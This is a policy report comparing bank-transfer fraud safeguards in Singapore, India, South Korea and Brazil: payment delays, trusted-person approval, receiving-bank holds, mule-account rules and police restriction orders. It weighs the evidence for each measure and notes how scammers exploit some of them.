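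This year's 17.9% fall in losses may also change. In October 2025, the banks cited police figures showing that losses in the first half of 2025 were 12.6% lower than a year earlier. The police now put that fall at 4.3%, which implies that they have raised their estimate of losses for the period by about S$44 million. If they revised the 2026 figure by the same proportion, this year's fall would be about 10%.

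Comparing accounts just above and just below S$50,000, before and after October 2025, would give a better estimate of the safeguard's effect. Both groups benefited from the blocked websites and phone lines, but only the larger accounts gained the automatic hold. The banks have the records needed for this comparison, including how many held payments customers cancelled and how many they let through.

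## India's proposal for a one-hour delay on larger transfers

In April 2026, India's central bank proposed a one-hour delay on most personal bank transfers of ₹10,000 (roughly $100) or more. Unlike the British power to delay and Singapore's automatic hold, it would have applied to ordinary transfers from ordinary accounts. The payer could have cancelled the transfer during the hour, or skipped the wait by exempting the payment or the payee.

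In November, the central bank published draft rules that did not include the delay. The rules would instead let customers limit or block their own payments, or have someone they trust approve larger ones.

### Why the central bank wanted a delay

The Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (April 9, 2026) makes the case for the delay. India already requires two-factor authentication for digital payments. The Reserve Bank says that measures like this have made account takeovers negligible, and that most fraud is now APP fraud, which stronger authentication does little to prevent.

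The paper gives these figures from the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal, where victims report fraud. A crore is 10 million, and the last column is losses divided by cases.

| Year | Reported cases | Reported losses | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 260,000 | ₹551 crore | ₹21,000 |
| 2022 | 690,000 | ₹2,290 crore | ₹33,000 |
| 2023 | 1.31 million | ₹7,465 crore | ₹57,000 |
| 2024 | 2.4 million | ₹22,848 crore | ₹95,000 |
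| 2025 | 2.8 million | ₹22,931 crore | ₹82,000 |

Losses in 2025 were about 42 times those of 2021, but almost all of the increase had happened by 2024. In 2025, cases rose 17% and losses rose less than 1%. Some of the earlier growth may have come from more victims using the portal. The figures do not separate APP fraud from account takeovers, so they show that fraud is a large problem but do not confirm the Reserve Bank's view of which kind is responsible.

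The proposal exempted payments to merchants. Banks and payment firms check merchants before letting them accept payments, and the payment networks typically offer chargebacks. Transfers between individuals have no comparable protection, and the Reserve Bank says the remedies available afterward are slow and recover little.

### How the hour would have worked

Suppose a fraudster posing as a hospital clerk calls a man at 2 p.m. and says his nephew has been in an accident and needs ₹60,000 for surgery. The man orders the transfer at 2:10. His bank provisionally debits his account, so he cannot spend the ₹60,000, but does not send the money until 3:10. At 2:30 he reaches his nephew, who is at work and unhurt, so he cancels the transfer and gets the money back. Without the delay, an instant transfer would have reached the fraudster's account at 2:10, 20 minutes before he reached his nephew.

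The payer could cancel for any reason. If the transfer looked unusual, his bank could also contact him during the hour, explain its suspicion and ask him to confirm. If he still wanted to pay, the bank would have to send the money. It would also send the money if he did nothing.

The delay would have covered transfers by individuals, sole proprietors and partnerships, but not recurring payments, checks or payments to merchants. A shopkeeper who paid a wholesaler ₹30,000 by ordinary bank transfer could still have faced the delay.

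The Reserve Bank of India chose an hour because of what fraud investigators call the "golden hour," the period just after a payment when the chance of stopping the money from moving on is highest. It also considered a delay at the recipient's bank, but suggested a delay only at the payer's bank because that would be easier to set up. The paper still lists as an advantage the second layer of protection from a delay at the recipient's bank, which the suggested design would not have provided.

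The other advantages on the list are that a delay interrupts the fraudster's pressure on the victim, allows more time to detect the fraud, and reassures people who are nervous about digital payments. Interrupting the pressure is also the argument for Singapore's "cognitive break," and it applies best to invented emergencies like the hospital call. The paper does not estimate how many victims would cancel their transfers.

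### The ₹10,000 threshold

Transfers above ₹10,000 account for about 45% of reported fraud cases but about 98.5% of the money lost. If those shares hold for 2025, victims lost an average of about ₹179,000 in the 1.26 million larger cases and about ₹2,200 in the 1.54 million smaller ones. A ₹10,000 threshold would therefore cover nearly all the losses but leave out more than half of the victims.

A threshold of ₹50,000 would also cover most of the losses. For a separate proposal in the same paper, the Reserve Bank calculated that transfers above ₹50,000 account for nearly 92% of the value of reported fraud. Setting the threshold at ₹10,000 instead would cover roughly another 6.5% of losses, but it would also delay every genuine transfer between those amounts. The paper does not include the number of genuine transfers in that range or the total above ₹10,000, so its figures are not enough to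 judge whether the lower threshold is worthwhile.

The missing number matters because the delay would have applied even to transfers with no sign of fraud. Suppose that one in 5,000 delayed transfers is fraudulent, that the average fraudulent transfer is ₹100,000, and that one victim in ten cancels. The delay would then save an average of ₹2 per delayed transfer. The average harm to genuine payers, including the occasional family that urgently needs to pay a hospital bill, could be higher.

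The threshold applied to each transfer separately, so a fraudster who wanted ₹60,000 could have avoided the delay by asking for seven payments of less than ₹10,000. Singapore's rule makes this harder by adding up withdrawals over 24 hours. The Reserve Bank's paper is inconsistent about whether the delay covers a transfer of exactly ₹10,000. In the main text, the delay covers only transfers "exceeding" that amount, but the summary of the design includes transfers equal to it.

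### The whitelist and its weakness

The Reserve Bank proposed a whitelist that would let payers exempt payments from the delay, so that urgent ones would not be held up. Banks could offer either or both of two versions. In one, the payer authorizes the immediate release of a single transfer. In the other, the payer exempts a payee, and all later transfers to that payee go through without a wait.

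Exempting payees is convenient for regular payments. A tenant who pays her landlord ₹25,000 a month could add him once and never face the delay again. But if a scammer persuades her to add his account, she loses the protection for every payment to him. If each exemption covered only one payment, he would have to persuade her to skip the delay each time.

The Reserve Bank of India listed among the drawbacks that fraudsters "may persuade victims to bypass the safeguard." The man in the hospital example already believes that his nephew needs surgery immediately, so if the caller tells him to tap a button marked "urgent," he has every reason to do it. The transfer would then skip the one-hour delay in the kind of scam where the delay would have helped most.

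A waiting period for new whitelist entries would have reduced this risk. The tenant could add her landlord a day before the rent is due, while a scammer would have to keep his victim convinced until the next day. The Reserve Bank proposed a 24-hour wait for changing a trusted person, but not for adding to the whitelist. However, a wait would also stop an honest payer from speeding up a first payment to a real hospital. Any rule that exempted her instantly would also exempt a victim who sincerely believes he is in the same position.

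The remaining drawbacks on the Reserve Bank's list concern cost and convenience. Banks and payment systems would have to build queues for delayed transfers and a way to cancel them. The delay would conflict with the purpose of instant payments, and customers might not understand why some transfers were delayed and others were not.

### What the November draft left out

The Reserve Bank invited comments until May 8. It asked whether the delay's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, whether a one-hour delay and a ₹10,000 threshold were reasonable, and whether whitelisting should apply to payees, single transfers or both. It also asked whether banks should delay only the payments they considered risky, which would have brought the proposal closer to the British system.

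On November 23, the Reserve Bank published draft rules and invited comments until December 14. The draft follows public feedback on the April paper but does not include the one-hour delay, according to *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments* (Panda, 2026). The article gives no reason for the omission and does not describe what banks, payment firms or users had told the Reserve Bank. *RBI proposes ‘Stop Switch’ for bank customers to block digital payments* (IANS, 2026) quotes a Reserve Bank statement about the need to give customers "greater control" over their use of digital payments, which explains the measures in the draft but not why the delay was left out.

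The customer controls and the trusted-person rules would take effect on July 1, 2027, though a bank could adopt them earlier.

### Approval by a trusted person

The draft keeps a one-hour period but uses it for approval by a trusted person. A customer could nominate an adult, such as a daughter or a friend, to approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. The trusted person would see the amount, the recipient's details and any note from the customer, and would have one hour to approve the transfer. If they refused or did not answer, the bank would reject it.

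| | One-hour delay, April paper | Trusted-person approval, November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | All individuals, sole proprietors and partnerships | Individuals who choose it, including some joint account holders |
| Transfers covered | ₹10,000 or more | Above an amount the customer sets |
| Transfers between people on UPI, India's instant phone payment system | Included | Exempt |
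| If nobody acts within the hour | The bank sends the money | The bank rejects the transfer |
| How the payer avoids the check | Whitelists the payment or payee | Opts out, with a 24-hour wait |

This gives a deceived customer better protection than the delay would, because someone the fraudster has not been talking to makes the decision. If the man in the hospital example had nominated his daughter, she could call her cousin before approving the ₹60,000. The fraudster could not avoid her check by telling the man to change his trusted person, since the change would take 24 hours and the bank would have to notify her before it took effect.

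But the scammer could tell the man to pay through UPI, where the draft does not require her approval. A customer could reduce this risk by setting a low limit on UPI payments, but the scammer might persuade him to raise it. The April version exempted only UPI payments to merchants, so it would have covered this transfer.

The larger limitation is that customers have to sign up. In April, the Reserve Bank had suggested requiring a trusted person's approval for transfers above ₹50,000 by people aged 70 or over and people with disabilities. The most important change in the November draft is that it no longer requires anyone to use the facility. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) describes the draft as extending the facility from older customers to everyone, but the April paper already offered it to other customers as an option. Some people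 who will fall for a scam may not sign up because they think it could never happen to them.

Under a compulsory scheme, a 75-year-old who manages her money well would have needed another person's permission to make a large transfer until she opted out. The Reserve Bank also worried about giving someone with no legal interest in an account so much influence over it. It compared this with Ireland, where a bank can call a customer's trusted contact if it suspects fraud, but the contact cannot decide what happens to the payment.

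Under the draft, the trusted person could only approve or reject transfers. They could not see the customer's balance or start a payment, and they would not be liable for their decisions, according to Mint's *RBI proposes new rules to protect bank accounts from fraud*. A dishonest relative could therefore block the customer's transfers but could not use the role to take money. A trusted person who missed the message would also block the payment, so customers would need to choose someone easy to reach.

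### Limits and the stop switch

The draft would also let customers turn off individual payment channels, such as UPI or internet banking, or close them at certain hours, such as overnight. Customers could cap a single transfer, the amount sent to one recipient, or a day's total. These limits could only be lower than the existing ones. If a bank allows UPI payments of up to ₹100,000, a customer could lower her limit to ₹20,000 but not raise it to ₹150,000, as Mint explains.

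The stop switch would go further, letting a customer block all new payments with one action, including any ordered by someone else using her access. It would also prevent anyone from setting up new recurring payments or registering the account with another UPI app. Money could still come in, and existing recurring payments, loan installments and bank charges would continue.

A stop switch is most useful to someone who realizes that a thief has her login details. The Reserve Bank had called account takeovers negligible in April, and the switch does much less against APP fraud, which the bank considered the main problem. A customer who believes a scammer's story has no reason to block his own transfer, and the switch cannot recover the money after he sends it. A limit he set months earlier could reduce the loss, unless the scammer persuades him to raise it. The draft lets banks decide whether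 to require a wait before they turn a blocked channel back on.

One automatic safeguard in the draft does depend on time. New customers would start with digital payments switched off. For the first 24 hours after a customer turned on a payment channel other than a card, the bank would have to cap the total she could transfer, and she could not change the cap. Each bank would set the amount according to its view of the risk.

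From January 1, 2027, the draft would also widen the definition of negligence by banks to include failing to send required payment alerts or to act promptly on a customer's complaint. The change builds on rules about customers' liability for fraud that the Reserve Bank of India announced in June in *RBI Issues Amendment Directions on ‘Review of Framework of Limiting Customer Liability’* (2026).

### A 12-hour wait after a change of contact details

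The Reserve Bank had already adopted a longer automatic wait for some payment firms. Its directions of November 5, 2026, require them to block online transactions for at least 12 hours after a customer changes the phone number or email address linked to a payment instrument, NDTV Profit reports. The rule resembles Singapore's 12-hour restrictions after a customer sets up banking on a new phone.

Suppose a thief gets into a woman's mobile wallet and replaces her phone number with his own, so that payment codes and alerts go to him. The wait keeps him from spending her money online that evening. If the wallet company also warns her at her old number, she has until the next morning to report the theft.

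The directions cover non-bank payment companies, including wallet issuers, card networks and firms that process payments for merchants. Large and medium-sized companies had to comply as soon as the Reserve Bank published the directions, while small ones have until April 1, 2028.

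## Holding money at the receiving bank: South Korea, Brazil and India

The receiving bank can also hold a payment. The money arrives at once, but the recipient cannot spend it until the hold ends. South Korea makes people wait 30 minutes before they can withdraw a large deposit from a cash machine. Brazilian banks can block a suspicious instant payment for up to 72 hours, and India has drafted rules that would let a bank hold money for up to 60 days.

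A hold at the receiving bank can help a victim who had no doubts when she paid. If she discovers the fraud an hour later, the money may still be in the first account it reached, and sometimes the bank spots the fraud before she does. But the recipient, who may have done nothing wrong, has to wait for the money.

### What the receiving bank can see

The receiving bank knows when the holder opened the account, what he told it about his income, who else has paid into the account and how quickly he takes the money out. TaxTMI, an Indian legal website, summarizes a court case in which a customer who had declared very modest means received about ₹19 million and withdrew about ₹15.6 million within a few months. Another customer opened an account shortly before similarly large sums passed through it. A victim's bank would have seen only her own payment into these accounts.

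Honest customers can also show each of these signs. Someone who opens an account to collect money for a school trip will receive many small payments from different people, and a worker may withdraw his wages on payday. The signs are stronger evidence of fraud in combination, for example when money from strangers reaches a week-old account and leaves within minutes.

A single bank may still have too little information. South Korea's Financial Services Commission proposed a shared platform because each firm has experience of only a limited number of past frauds (*Authorities Propose Plans to Set Up Anti-vishing Platform Using Artificial Intelligence Analytics*, 2025). Brazil already has a central directory that flags account holders at any bank who are linked to confirmed fraud. The Reserve Bank of India says it is working on a prototype that would give the payer's bank a risk score for the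 recipient before the money leaves, letting that bank use some of the receiving side's information.

### South Korea's 30-minute wait

South Koreans lost about ₩774.4 billion to voice phishing, or fraud by phone, in 2021, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Financial Measures to Stamp Out Vishing Scams* (2022). There were 30,900 cases, with an average loss of about ₩25 million. Korean banks can suspend an account that a fraudster has used, but this saves the money only if it is still in the account.

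South Korea's delayed-withdrawal rule gives victims and banks a little more time. If an account receives ₩1 million or more in one payment, the holder cannot withdraw or transfer that amount at a cash machine for 30 minutes. KEB Hana Bank's *보이스피싱 사기 예방 제도 및 서비스*, a notice to customers, explains that the rule covers banks, credit unions, the post office and some securities firms. It applies even when there is no sign of fraud, and customers do not have to sign up for it.

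If a victim sends ₩5 million at 1 p.m., the fraudster cannot withdraw it from a cash machine until 1:30. A victim who becomes suspicious as soon as she hangs up may have time to call her bank and get the receiving account suspended. The wait does not help someone who still believes in a fake investment.

The wait is only a minor inconvenience for honest recipients, partly because they can still withdraw the money immediately from a teller. A fraudster can do the same, but he has to go to a branch during opening hours and face an employee who may ask questions.

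The fraudster can also ask for smaller payments, but to stay below the ₩1 million threshold he would need at least 26 of them to collect the average loss of ₩25 million, and so many requests might make the victim suspicious. He can also forward the money by phone, since the wait applies only at cash machines. If he sends ₩1 million or more to another Korean account, however, a new 30-minute wait begins there. The rule therefore delays him from turning the money into cash, however many accounts it passes through, but the victim's bank has to find the right account in time.

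Fraudsters have also avoided cash machines by immediately converting victims' money into cryptocurrency and moving it out. In May 2025, three Korean exchanges agreed to bring back delays on cryptocurrency withdrawals that they had suspended, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"To Prevent Voice Phishing Abuse" Bithumb and Other Exchanges Resume Withdrawal Delay*. Open banking, which lets a customer move money from accounts at several banks with one app, has also been used for fraud. In response, the Financial Services Commission announced in 2022 a three-day block on transfers for people who join open banking remotely.

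These additions make it hard to isolate the effect of the 30-minute wait. The clearest recent figures are for account suspensions that resulted from shared fraud data. The Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Information Sharing Blocks 66.3 Billion Won in Damages* reports that, in nine months, the sharing platform led to the suspension of 7,009 accounts and blocked ₩66.36 billion in potential losses. That is about ₩9.5 million per account. Some of those accounts may have belonged to innocent people, and banks might have stopped some of the fraud without the platform.

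Korean customers can also choose to delay their own outgoing transfers. They set a wait of at least three hours and can cancel a transfer until 30 minutes before it goes through. Transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank still go through immediately, as do transfers ordered at a branch.

KEB Hana Bank lets customers sign up for the service online but requires them to visit a branch to cancel it. This makes it harder for a fraudster on the phone to persuade a victim to cancel. But the service helps only people who signed up before the fraudster called, whereas the cash-machine rule covers everyone.

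### Blocks and returns on Brazil's Pix

Pix is the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank created in 2020. The receiving bank can place a precautionary block on a Pix payment as soon as it reaches the account. The central bank's guide for payment firms, *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*, sets out the procedure. The receiving bank decides for itself what looks suspicious, must tell the recipient about the block, and has up to 72 hours to investigate before releasing the money or returning it to the payer. Since February 2026, banks have been able to block payments to companies as well as individuals.

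Banks have little time to investigate an instant payment when it arrives, so the central bank recommends that they regularly check all their customers against the shared directory, for example monthly, and program their systems to block payments to customers with many fraud records.

An honest recipient can shorten the wait only by returning the full payment to the sender, who can then pay him by other means. This helps a car seller whose buyer is still with him, but not someone whose customer has already left with the goods and might not pay again.

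If the receiving bank suspects nothing, the victim can use the special return mechanism (MED, its Portuguese initials). She has 80 days from the payment to make a claim in her banking app. The mechanism covers payments she was scammed into making and payments a thief made from her account.

The procedure puts speed ahead of proof:

1. Her bank opens the claim immediately, without first judging it or asking for a police report. It has to do so within 30 minutes of her complaint in 95% of cases.
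2. The receiving bank immediately blocks the disputed amount, or whatever is left in the account. If more money comes in while it investigates, it blocks that too, up to the disputed amount.
3. The receiving bank has seven days to decide whether its customer committed fraud.
4. If it confirms the fraud, the victim's bank has 72 hours to start the return.
5. The receiving bank then generally has six hours to send back the money it has blocked.

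MED excludes ordinary commercial disputes, such as a shop delivering a table late, and payments that the customer sent to the wrong person by mistake. A payer can seek a card chargeback for a purchase they don't recognize, but under MED the recipient must have committed the fraud.

MED has recovered only a small share of the money. In a presentation to the Pix Forum, Banco Central do Brasil (2022) put the figure at about 5% of the value lost to fraud and scams. It had risen to an average of 9.3% of the value that customers contested in 2025, according to the central bank's slides for banks, *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025). The consumer institute Idec counted requests rather than money, and reported in *Contribution to MED 2.0* (2024) that 9% of the 2.5 million requests in 2023 led to a refund.

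The 9.3% may understate recovery in genuine frauds, since some of the contested payments were probably not fraudulent. It still gives a rough value for r, the share of the money a victim would recover without a hold. If r is 0.09, stopping a R$1,000 fraud saves about R$910 that a later claim would not have recovered.

Recovery is low because the money leaves quickly. The 2022 presentation describes criminals spreading it across several accounts almost instantly. Before any of it can be blocked, the victim has to discover the fraud and complain, and her bank has to open a claim. Until 2026, the mechanism blocked money only in the first account, which was often already empty.

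Brazil's rules also give the receiving bank little financial reason to block payments early. If the bank accepts a claim and finds the account empty, it owes the victim nothing. It can become liable if it wrongly rejects a claim, so the rules encourage it more to judge claims carefully than to look for fraud before anyone complains. In Britain, by contrast, the receiving bank pays half of the victim's refund even if the fraudster has taken all the money.

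### Following the money through further accounts

Brazil's new version, MED 2.0, traces the money beyond the first account. The rules took effect on February 2, 2026, and banks had until May to finish preparing their systems, according to Estado de Minas' *Caiu em golpe no Pix?* (2026). The central bank says the tracing has been running since May 11, according to Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0 de valores* (2026).

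When a bank opens a claim, the central directory maps the later payments and identifies those most likely to have carried the stolen money. It then sends every bank that received one of those payments a request to block the money. Estado de Minas reports that the tracing can reach five accounts in succession.

The central bank's slides give a fictional example of a R$1,000 fraud. The fraudster's own account is empty by the time his bank receives the claim. The banks recover R$200 from one mule account, nothing from the next and R$50 from a third. Another account contains R$800 in blocked money, but the bank takes only the R$750 the victim is still owed. She gets all her money back, whereas the old mechanism would have recovered nothing.

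Real cases will often end less well, because someone may already have withdrawn the cash. Claims can also be cancelled because each bank judges whether its own customer was involved. If one bank decides that its customer was not, the directory cancels the claims against later accounts that it can no longer connect to the original payment.

Tracing also takes longer. The directory requests the returns one at a time, so this last step may take a full day when there are four receiving banks. With seven days for investigation and three for starting the return, the whole process can take 11 days, the maximum that Estado de Minas reports. The early blocks matter more than the length of the process because the money cannot move while the banks investigate.

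Blocking more accounts will also affect more honest people. If a fraudster uses stolen money to buy a phone, the shop is entitled to keep its payment. But its bank may have to block the money first and can take seven days to confirm that the sale was genuine. If the shop has already spent the money, the bank can block payments from the shop's other customers instead.

### India's draft on suspected mule accounts

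Indian banks already freeze accounts they suspect, but they have had no common procedure. In November 2025, the Kerala High Court ruled that a bank may temporarily freeze a suspicious account without warning the customer (Anamika MJ, 2025, *'Banks May Impose Immediate Debit Freeze On Suspicious Accounts'*). A warning would give a money mule time to empty the account, but a sudden freeze can leave an innocent customer unable to buy food. The court also told the Reserve Bank to write a procedure.

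The Supreme Court took up the question in a cyber fraud case that it had opened on its own initiative. On August 4, 2026, it gave the Reserve Bank four weeks to produce a procedure for accounts linked to such fraud, according to The Hitavada's *SC issues directions against cyber scams* (2026). It also ordered the states and the police to speed up adoption of systems for handling complaints and returning money to victims.

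*RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (Panda, 2026) describes the draft that followed in September. A bank would have to place an immediate hold on any transaction of ₹1,000 (roughly $10) or more that its monitoring systems flag as suspected mule activity. The warning signs include links to an already reported account and payments out of proportion to the customer's declared profile. The bank would have to tell the customer at once about the hold, the reason for it, how to get it lifted and which employee to contact.

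For a hold that began on June 1, 2027, the deadlines would be:

| Latest date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| June 21 | The customer explains the payment |
| July 1 | The bank decides. If it is not satisfied, it continues the hold and reports the case to the police |
| July 31 | The hold ends, unless the police or another authority has ordered the bank to continue it |

The bank has ten days to decide after it receives the explanation, so a customer who replies sooner gets an earlier decision. A customer who sends an invoice on June 2 should have an answer by June 12. If she sends nothing, the bank still has to decide by July 1.

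Because a hold can last at most 60 days, a bank cannot freeze money indefinitely while it waits for the police to reply. But if the bank rejects an honest explanation, the customer may have to wait the full 60 days. She can complain to a designated officer at the bank, who has 30 days to resolve the complaint, so even a successful complaint might save her only part of that time.

The ₹1,000 minimum could produce many of these cases. The one-hour delay that the Reserve Bank proposed in April has a threshold of ₹10,000, although it would apply to ordinary transfers, while this hold requires a flag. A low minimum makes it harder for mules to split payments into amounts too small to hold. However, asking a street vendor to document a ₹1,200 sale may cost the vendor and the bank more than the payment is worth.

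The Reserve Bank took comments until October 2 and proposed to start the rules on April 1, 2027.

### A yearly ceiling on incoming money

The Reserve Bank of India's April 2026 discussion paper suggested another hold at the receiving bank, which would not depend on whether a payment looked suspicious. Most accounts held by individuals, sole proprietors and partnerships would start with a limit on the total they could receive in a year. The Reserve Bank suggested a limit of ₹2.5 million, which each bank could lower. A customer could have the limit removed by giving the bank evidence of income, business revenue or wealth.

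Money above the ceiling would arrive as a "shadow credit," which the customer could not use until the bank was satisfied that the payment was genuine. If the customer could not convince the bank within about 30 days, the bank would send the money back.

A client might pay another ₹200,000 to a freelance designer who has already received ₹2.5 million this year. She could show her bank the invoice and have the ceiling removed. But if she works without written contracts and the bank rejects her explanation, the money returns to the client after she has done the work, and she has to persuade the client to pay her again.

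The ceiling would be a slow defense against a new mule account. The average reported fraud in India in 2025 was about ₹82,000, so a mule could receive the proceeds of about 30 average frauds before reaching ₹2.5 million. A lower limit could let a bank catch the mule earlier, but the bank would have to ask many more honest customers for documents. Criminals could also spread the money over more accounts, although they would need to recruit more mules.

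Panda reports that the November draft omits both the ceiling and the one-hour delay. The Reserve Bank may not have abandoned either. Its Payment Systems Report of November 30 still lists both among the measures it is exploring, according to Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026).

### When the recipient is innocent

A hold harms the account holder most when the bank freezes the whole account. Suppose an Indian taxi driver has ₹40,000 in his account and a passenger pays him ₹3,000 with stolen money. He can still use the ₹40,000 if his bank holds only the payment, but if it freezes the account, he loses access to all ₹43,000 and possibly to his next fares.

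*Mule Accounts and Cyber Fraud*, a note by the Indian law firm AMLEGALS, draws the same distinction between holding identified funds and freezing money unconnected with the suspected fraud. The Reserve Bank's draft would allow a hold on the whole account only as a last resort and in exceptional circumstances. A complete freeze may be justified when a mule's account exists only to receive stolen money, because a hold on one payment lets the mule keep collecting from other victims until the bank flags those payments too.

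A fraud record can harm a customer after the hold ends. In Brazil, a bank that confirms a fraud must reject all further Pix payments to and from the customer's account. If the bank is wrong, a shopkeeper may lose her main way of getting paid until the bank cancels the record.

Fraudsters also exploit these protections. In one Brazilian scheme, a customer pays a shop R$500 and then claims to have sent it by mistake. The shopkeeper sends R$500 back in a new transfer, often to a different account. The customer then tells his own bank that the first payment was fraudulent. If the claim succeeds, the shop has to return that payment as well, for a net loss of R$500.

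The shopkeeper can avoid this by using the return button on the original payment, which links the refund to it. If she uses it while a claim is open, her bank must reject the claim. Since September 2026, a recipient who loses money to a false claim has had 80 days instead of 30 to contest the return, according to *Nova regra do Pix amplia prazo para contestar golpe* (2026). Her position is still weaker than the original claimant's, because his bank had to open his claim without examining it, while hers may first decide whether she has a case.

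Korean fraudsters use account suspensions for extortion. According to KEB Hana Bank, they send small sums from a victim's account to many other people, whose banks then suspend the receiving accounts. The fraudsters demand money from the holders of the suspended accounts in return for getting the suspensions lifted.

Until 2026, Korean banks had no deadline for reviewing an objection from someone in this position. In May, the Financial Supervisory Service announced that banks would have to give account holders a result within five business days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Account Frozen by Voice Phishing?*. A quick review gives the account holder less reason to pay the fraudster. Holding only the disputed deposit would weaken the scheme further, because few people would pay to release a small sum that was never theirs.

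## Scam victims who override holds, and orders they cannot override

When a bank holds a payment and asks the customer to confirm it, she can reject one that a thief made from her account. If a scammer has persuaded her to send the money, however, she will probably approve the payment, and the hold will only have delayed the fraud.

Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to block a scam victim's bank accounts for up to 180 days, even if the victim insists that nobody is deceiving them. American brokerages can hold suspicious withdrawals by older customers for up to 11 weeks, and their regulator wants to raise that to 29 weeks. These powers can protect people whom an ordinary hold cannot, but only by overriding adults' decisions about their own money.

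### Payments that victims make themselves

Victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026, or about 13,600 cases, according to the Singapore Police Force. In most of these cases, the scammer never controlled the victim's account.

The share was 78.8% a year earlier. It rose even though self-made transfers fell by about 12%, from roughly 15,500 cases, because all other cases fell by about 22%. This pattern is consistent with Singapore's new safeguards working better against theft than against deception, but the country introduced so many measures at about the same time that the figures can't confirm it.

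These percentages count cases, and self-made transfers can make up an even larger share of the money lost. In the first nine months of 2024, they accounted for 86% of scam reports and 94% of losses, according to TRT World's *Singapore anti-scam law lets police freeze bank accounts*. Thieves who take over an account have to work within its payment limits and hope the owner doesn't notice. A victim who believes the scammer's story can raise her limits, sell her investments and keep paying for years.

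### How scammers prepare victims for the bank's questions

A scammer who expects the bank to call can tell the victim what to say. Lianhe Zaobao's *反诈新法赋予警方限制账户权力* (2026) reports that Goh Pei Ming, a senior minister of state for home affairs, told Singapore's Parliament in September 2026 that scammers had taught victims how to answer bank staff to avoid scrutiny. A victim might calmly describe an investment as a loan to a cousin, or say that she has met the recipient, which gives staff little reason to keep asking.

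Victims may lie for reasons that seem good to them. In Singapore's most common form of official impersonation, the caller accuses the victim of money laundering and tells her to move her savings to a "safety account" for the investigation. If she believes the caller, she may think that confiding in a cashier would get her into worse trouble.

Secrecy also keeps the people most likely to recognize the scam from hearing about it. A daughter who hears that her mother is sending money to a celebrity will object at once, so the scammer gains from contacting the mother when she is alone.

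A hold doesn't necessarily weaken the victim's belief in the scam, because the scammer can stay in touch throughout. He can reassure her about the bank's call, or tell her to whitelist his account where the rules allow it. She may also see apparent evidence that the scheme is real. Some job scams pay small commissions before asking for larger sums, and fake investment apps display rising profits. A victim who watches her balance grow during a 24-hour hold may be more confident by the end of it.

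### Warnings, messages and visits

A customer who sees a generic warning that her payment could be a scam may already have considered that and decided it isn't. A specific warning that describes what has been happening to her gives her a reason to reconsider.

Specific warnings suit official impersonation scams because the scammers follow a narrow script. In 94.2% of these cases in Singapore, the victim first heard from someone claiming to be from her bank, another financial firm or her phone company. The caller mentioned a suspicious card payment, a new phone line or an unpaid bill. When the victim denied knowing about it, the caller transferred her to a supposed official. If a bank employee describes this sequence before the victim mentions it, she has to explain how the employee knew.

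But the employee has to guess which scam it is. A warning about fake police officers may reassure a woman sending money to an online boyfriend, since nobody has pretended to be a police officer to her. If she has given a false reason for the payment, the bank will probably choose a warning to match it.

FINRA, which regulates American brokerages, cites research in *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) that gives some support to both a pause and a specific warning. Some of this research suggests that strong emotion makes people more susceptible to fraud, and other work indicates that awareness of particular scams helps protect them from losses. Neither finding shows how many deceived customers cancel a payment when a bank holds it and explains the scam. FINRA expects delays to help most where a brokerage knows the common schemes and how to talk to the customer.

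A bank could measure this directly by randomly assigning suspicious payments to a generic message, a specific message or a phone call, and comparing the results. It would need to follow customers for some months, because a victim who cancels one payment may send the money later through another bank, so counting only cancellations would overstate how well every method works.

Training people before a scammer reaches them is another approach. About 5,000 people joined Singapore's National Simulated Scams Exercise, a pilot from March to August 2026 that used automated calls to imitate scams in which callers pose as officials. The participation figure does not measure how they would handle a real call, which would come without notice and might last for hours.

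Singapore's police and partner banks also send text messages to people they believe are being scammed. In three operations in the first half of 2026, they sent more than 11,700 messages to over 9,180 people. The police say this averted more than S$99.5 million of potential losses, or about S$10,800 per person.

That total is an estimate of payments that never happened, and the police give no calculation for it. It depends heavily on how much each person would otherwise have lost. The median scam loss in the same period was S$1,350, while the average was about S$24,400 because a few victims lost very large sums. The messages saved about S$12 million if each person who got one avoided the median loss, or S$224 million if each avoided the average loss. Both figures assume that every message worked and that nobody would have stopped paying without one.

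The same caution applies to a two-month operation in which five banks used software to automate repetitive steps. It disrupted more than 600 scam attempts and averted over S$38 million in losses, or about S$63,000 per attempt, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026). The operation may have been one of the three above, so adding the totals could count some of the money twice.

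The police could get a better estimate by sending the messages in random order over a week or two and using the people still waiting as a comparison group. Some of them would lose money during the wait, which is a serious objection, but the police may be unable to reach thousands of people on the same day anyway.

Unlike a message, a phone call or visit lets an officer respond to what the victim says. But it takes far more time and doesn't always work. One Singapore officer spent more than two weeks calling and visiting a man in his seventies who refused to believe that his trading app was fake. His case became public because persuasion failed, so it doesn't show how often officers succeed.

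People who already have doubts are much easier to help. Singapore's anti-scam helpline receives around 500 calls a day, and about 84% of its calls have come from people asking whether something is a scam. A bank can easily give customers the number during a hold, but a victim who is certain the scammer's story is true has no reason to call.

### Singapore's restriction orders

The Protection from Scams Act, which came into force on July 1, 2025, lets the police order banks to stop a victim's outgoing payments, cash withdrawals and borrowing. It is meant for victims whom nobody can convince that they are being scammed.

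LawPlayer's online copy of the *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2025) sets out a two-part test for an order. The officer must have reason to believe that a scam victim will send money to a scammer, withdraw cash to give to the scammer, or borrow money for the scammer's benefit. The order must also be necessary to protect the victim, considering how long the police, relatives or others need to put safeguards in place. The Act does not require the victim's consent or a court's approval.

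In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (Sun, 2025), the minister of state said that before issuing an order, officers would consider whether the victim was still in contact with the scammer, had already sent money, still believed the scammer and was likely to pay again. The director of the police's Commercial Affairs Department, or a deputy in the director's absence, approves each order. The police may decide not to issue one if a milder arrangement would work, such as a sibling watching the victim's payments through a joint account.

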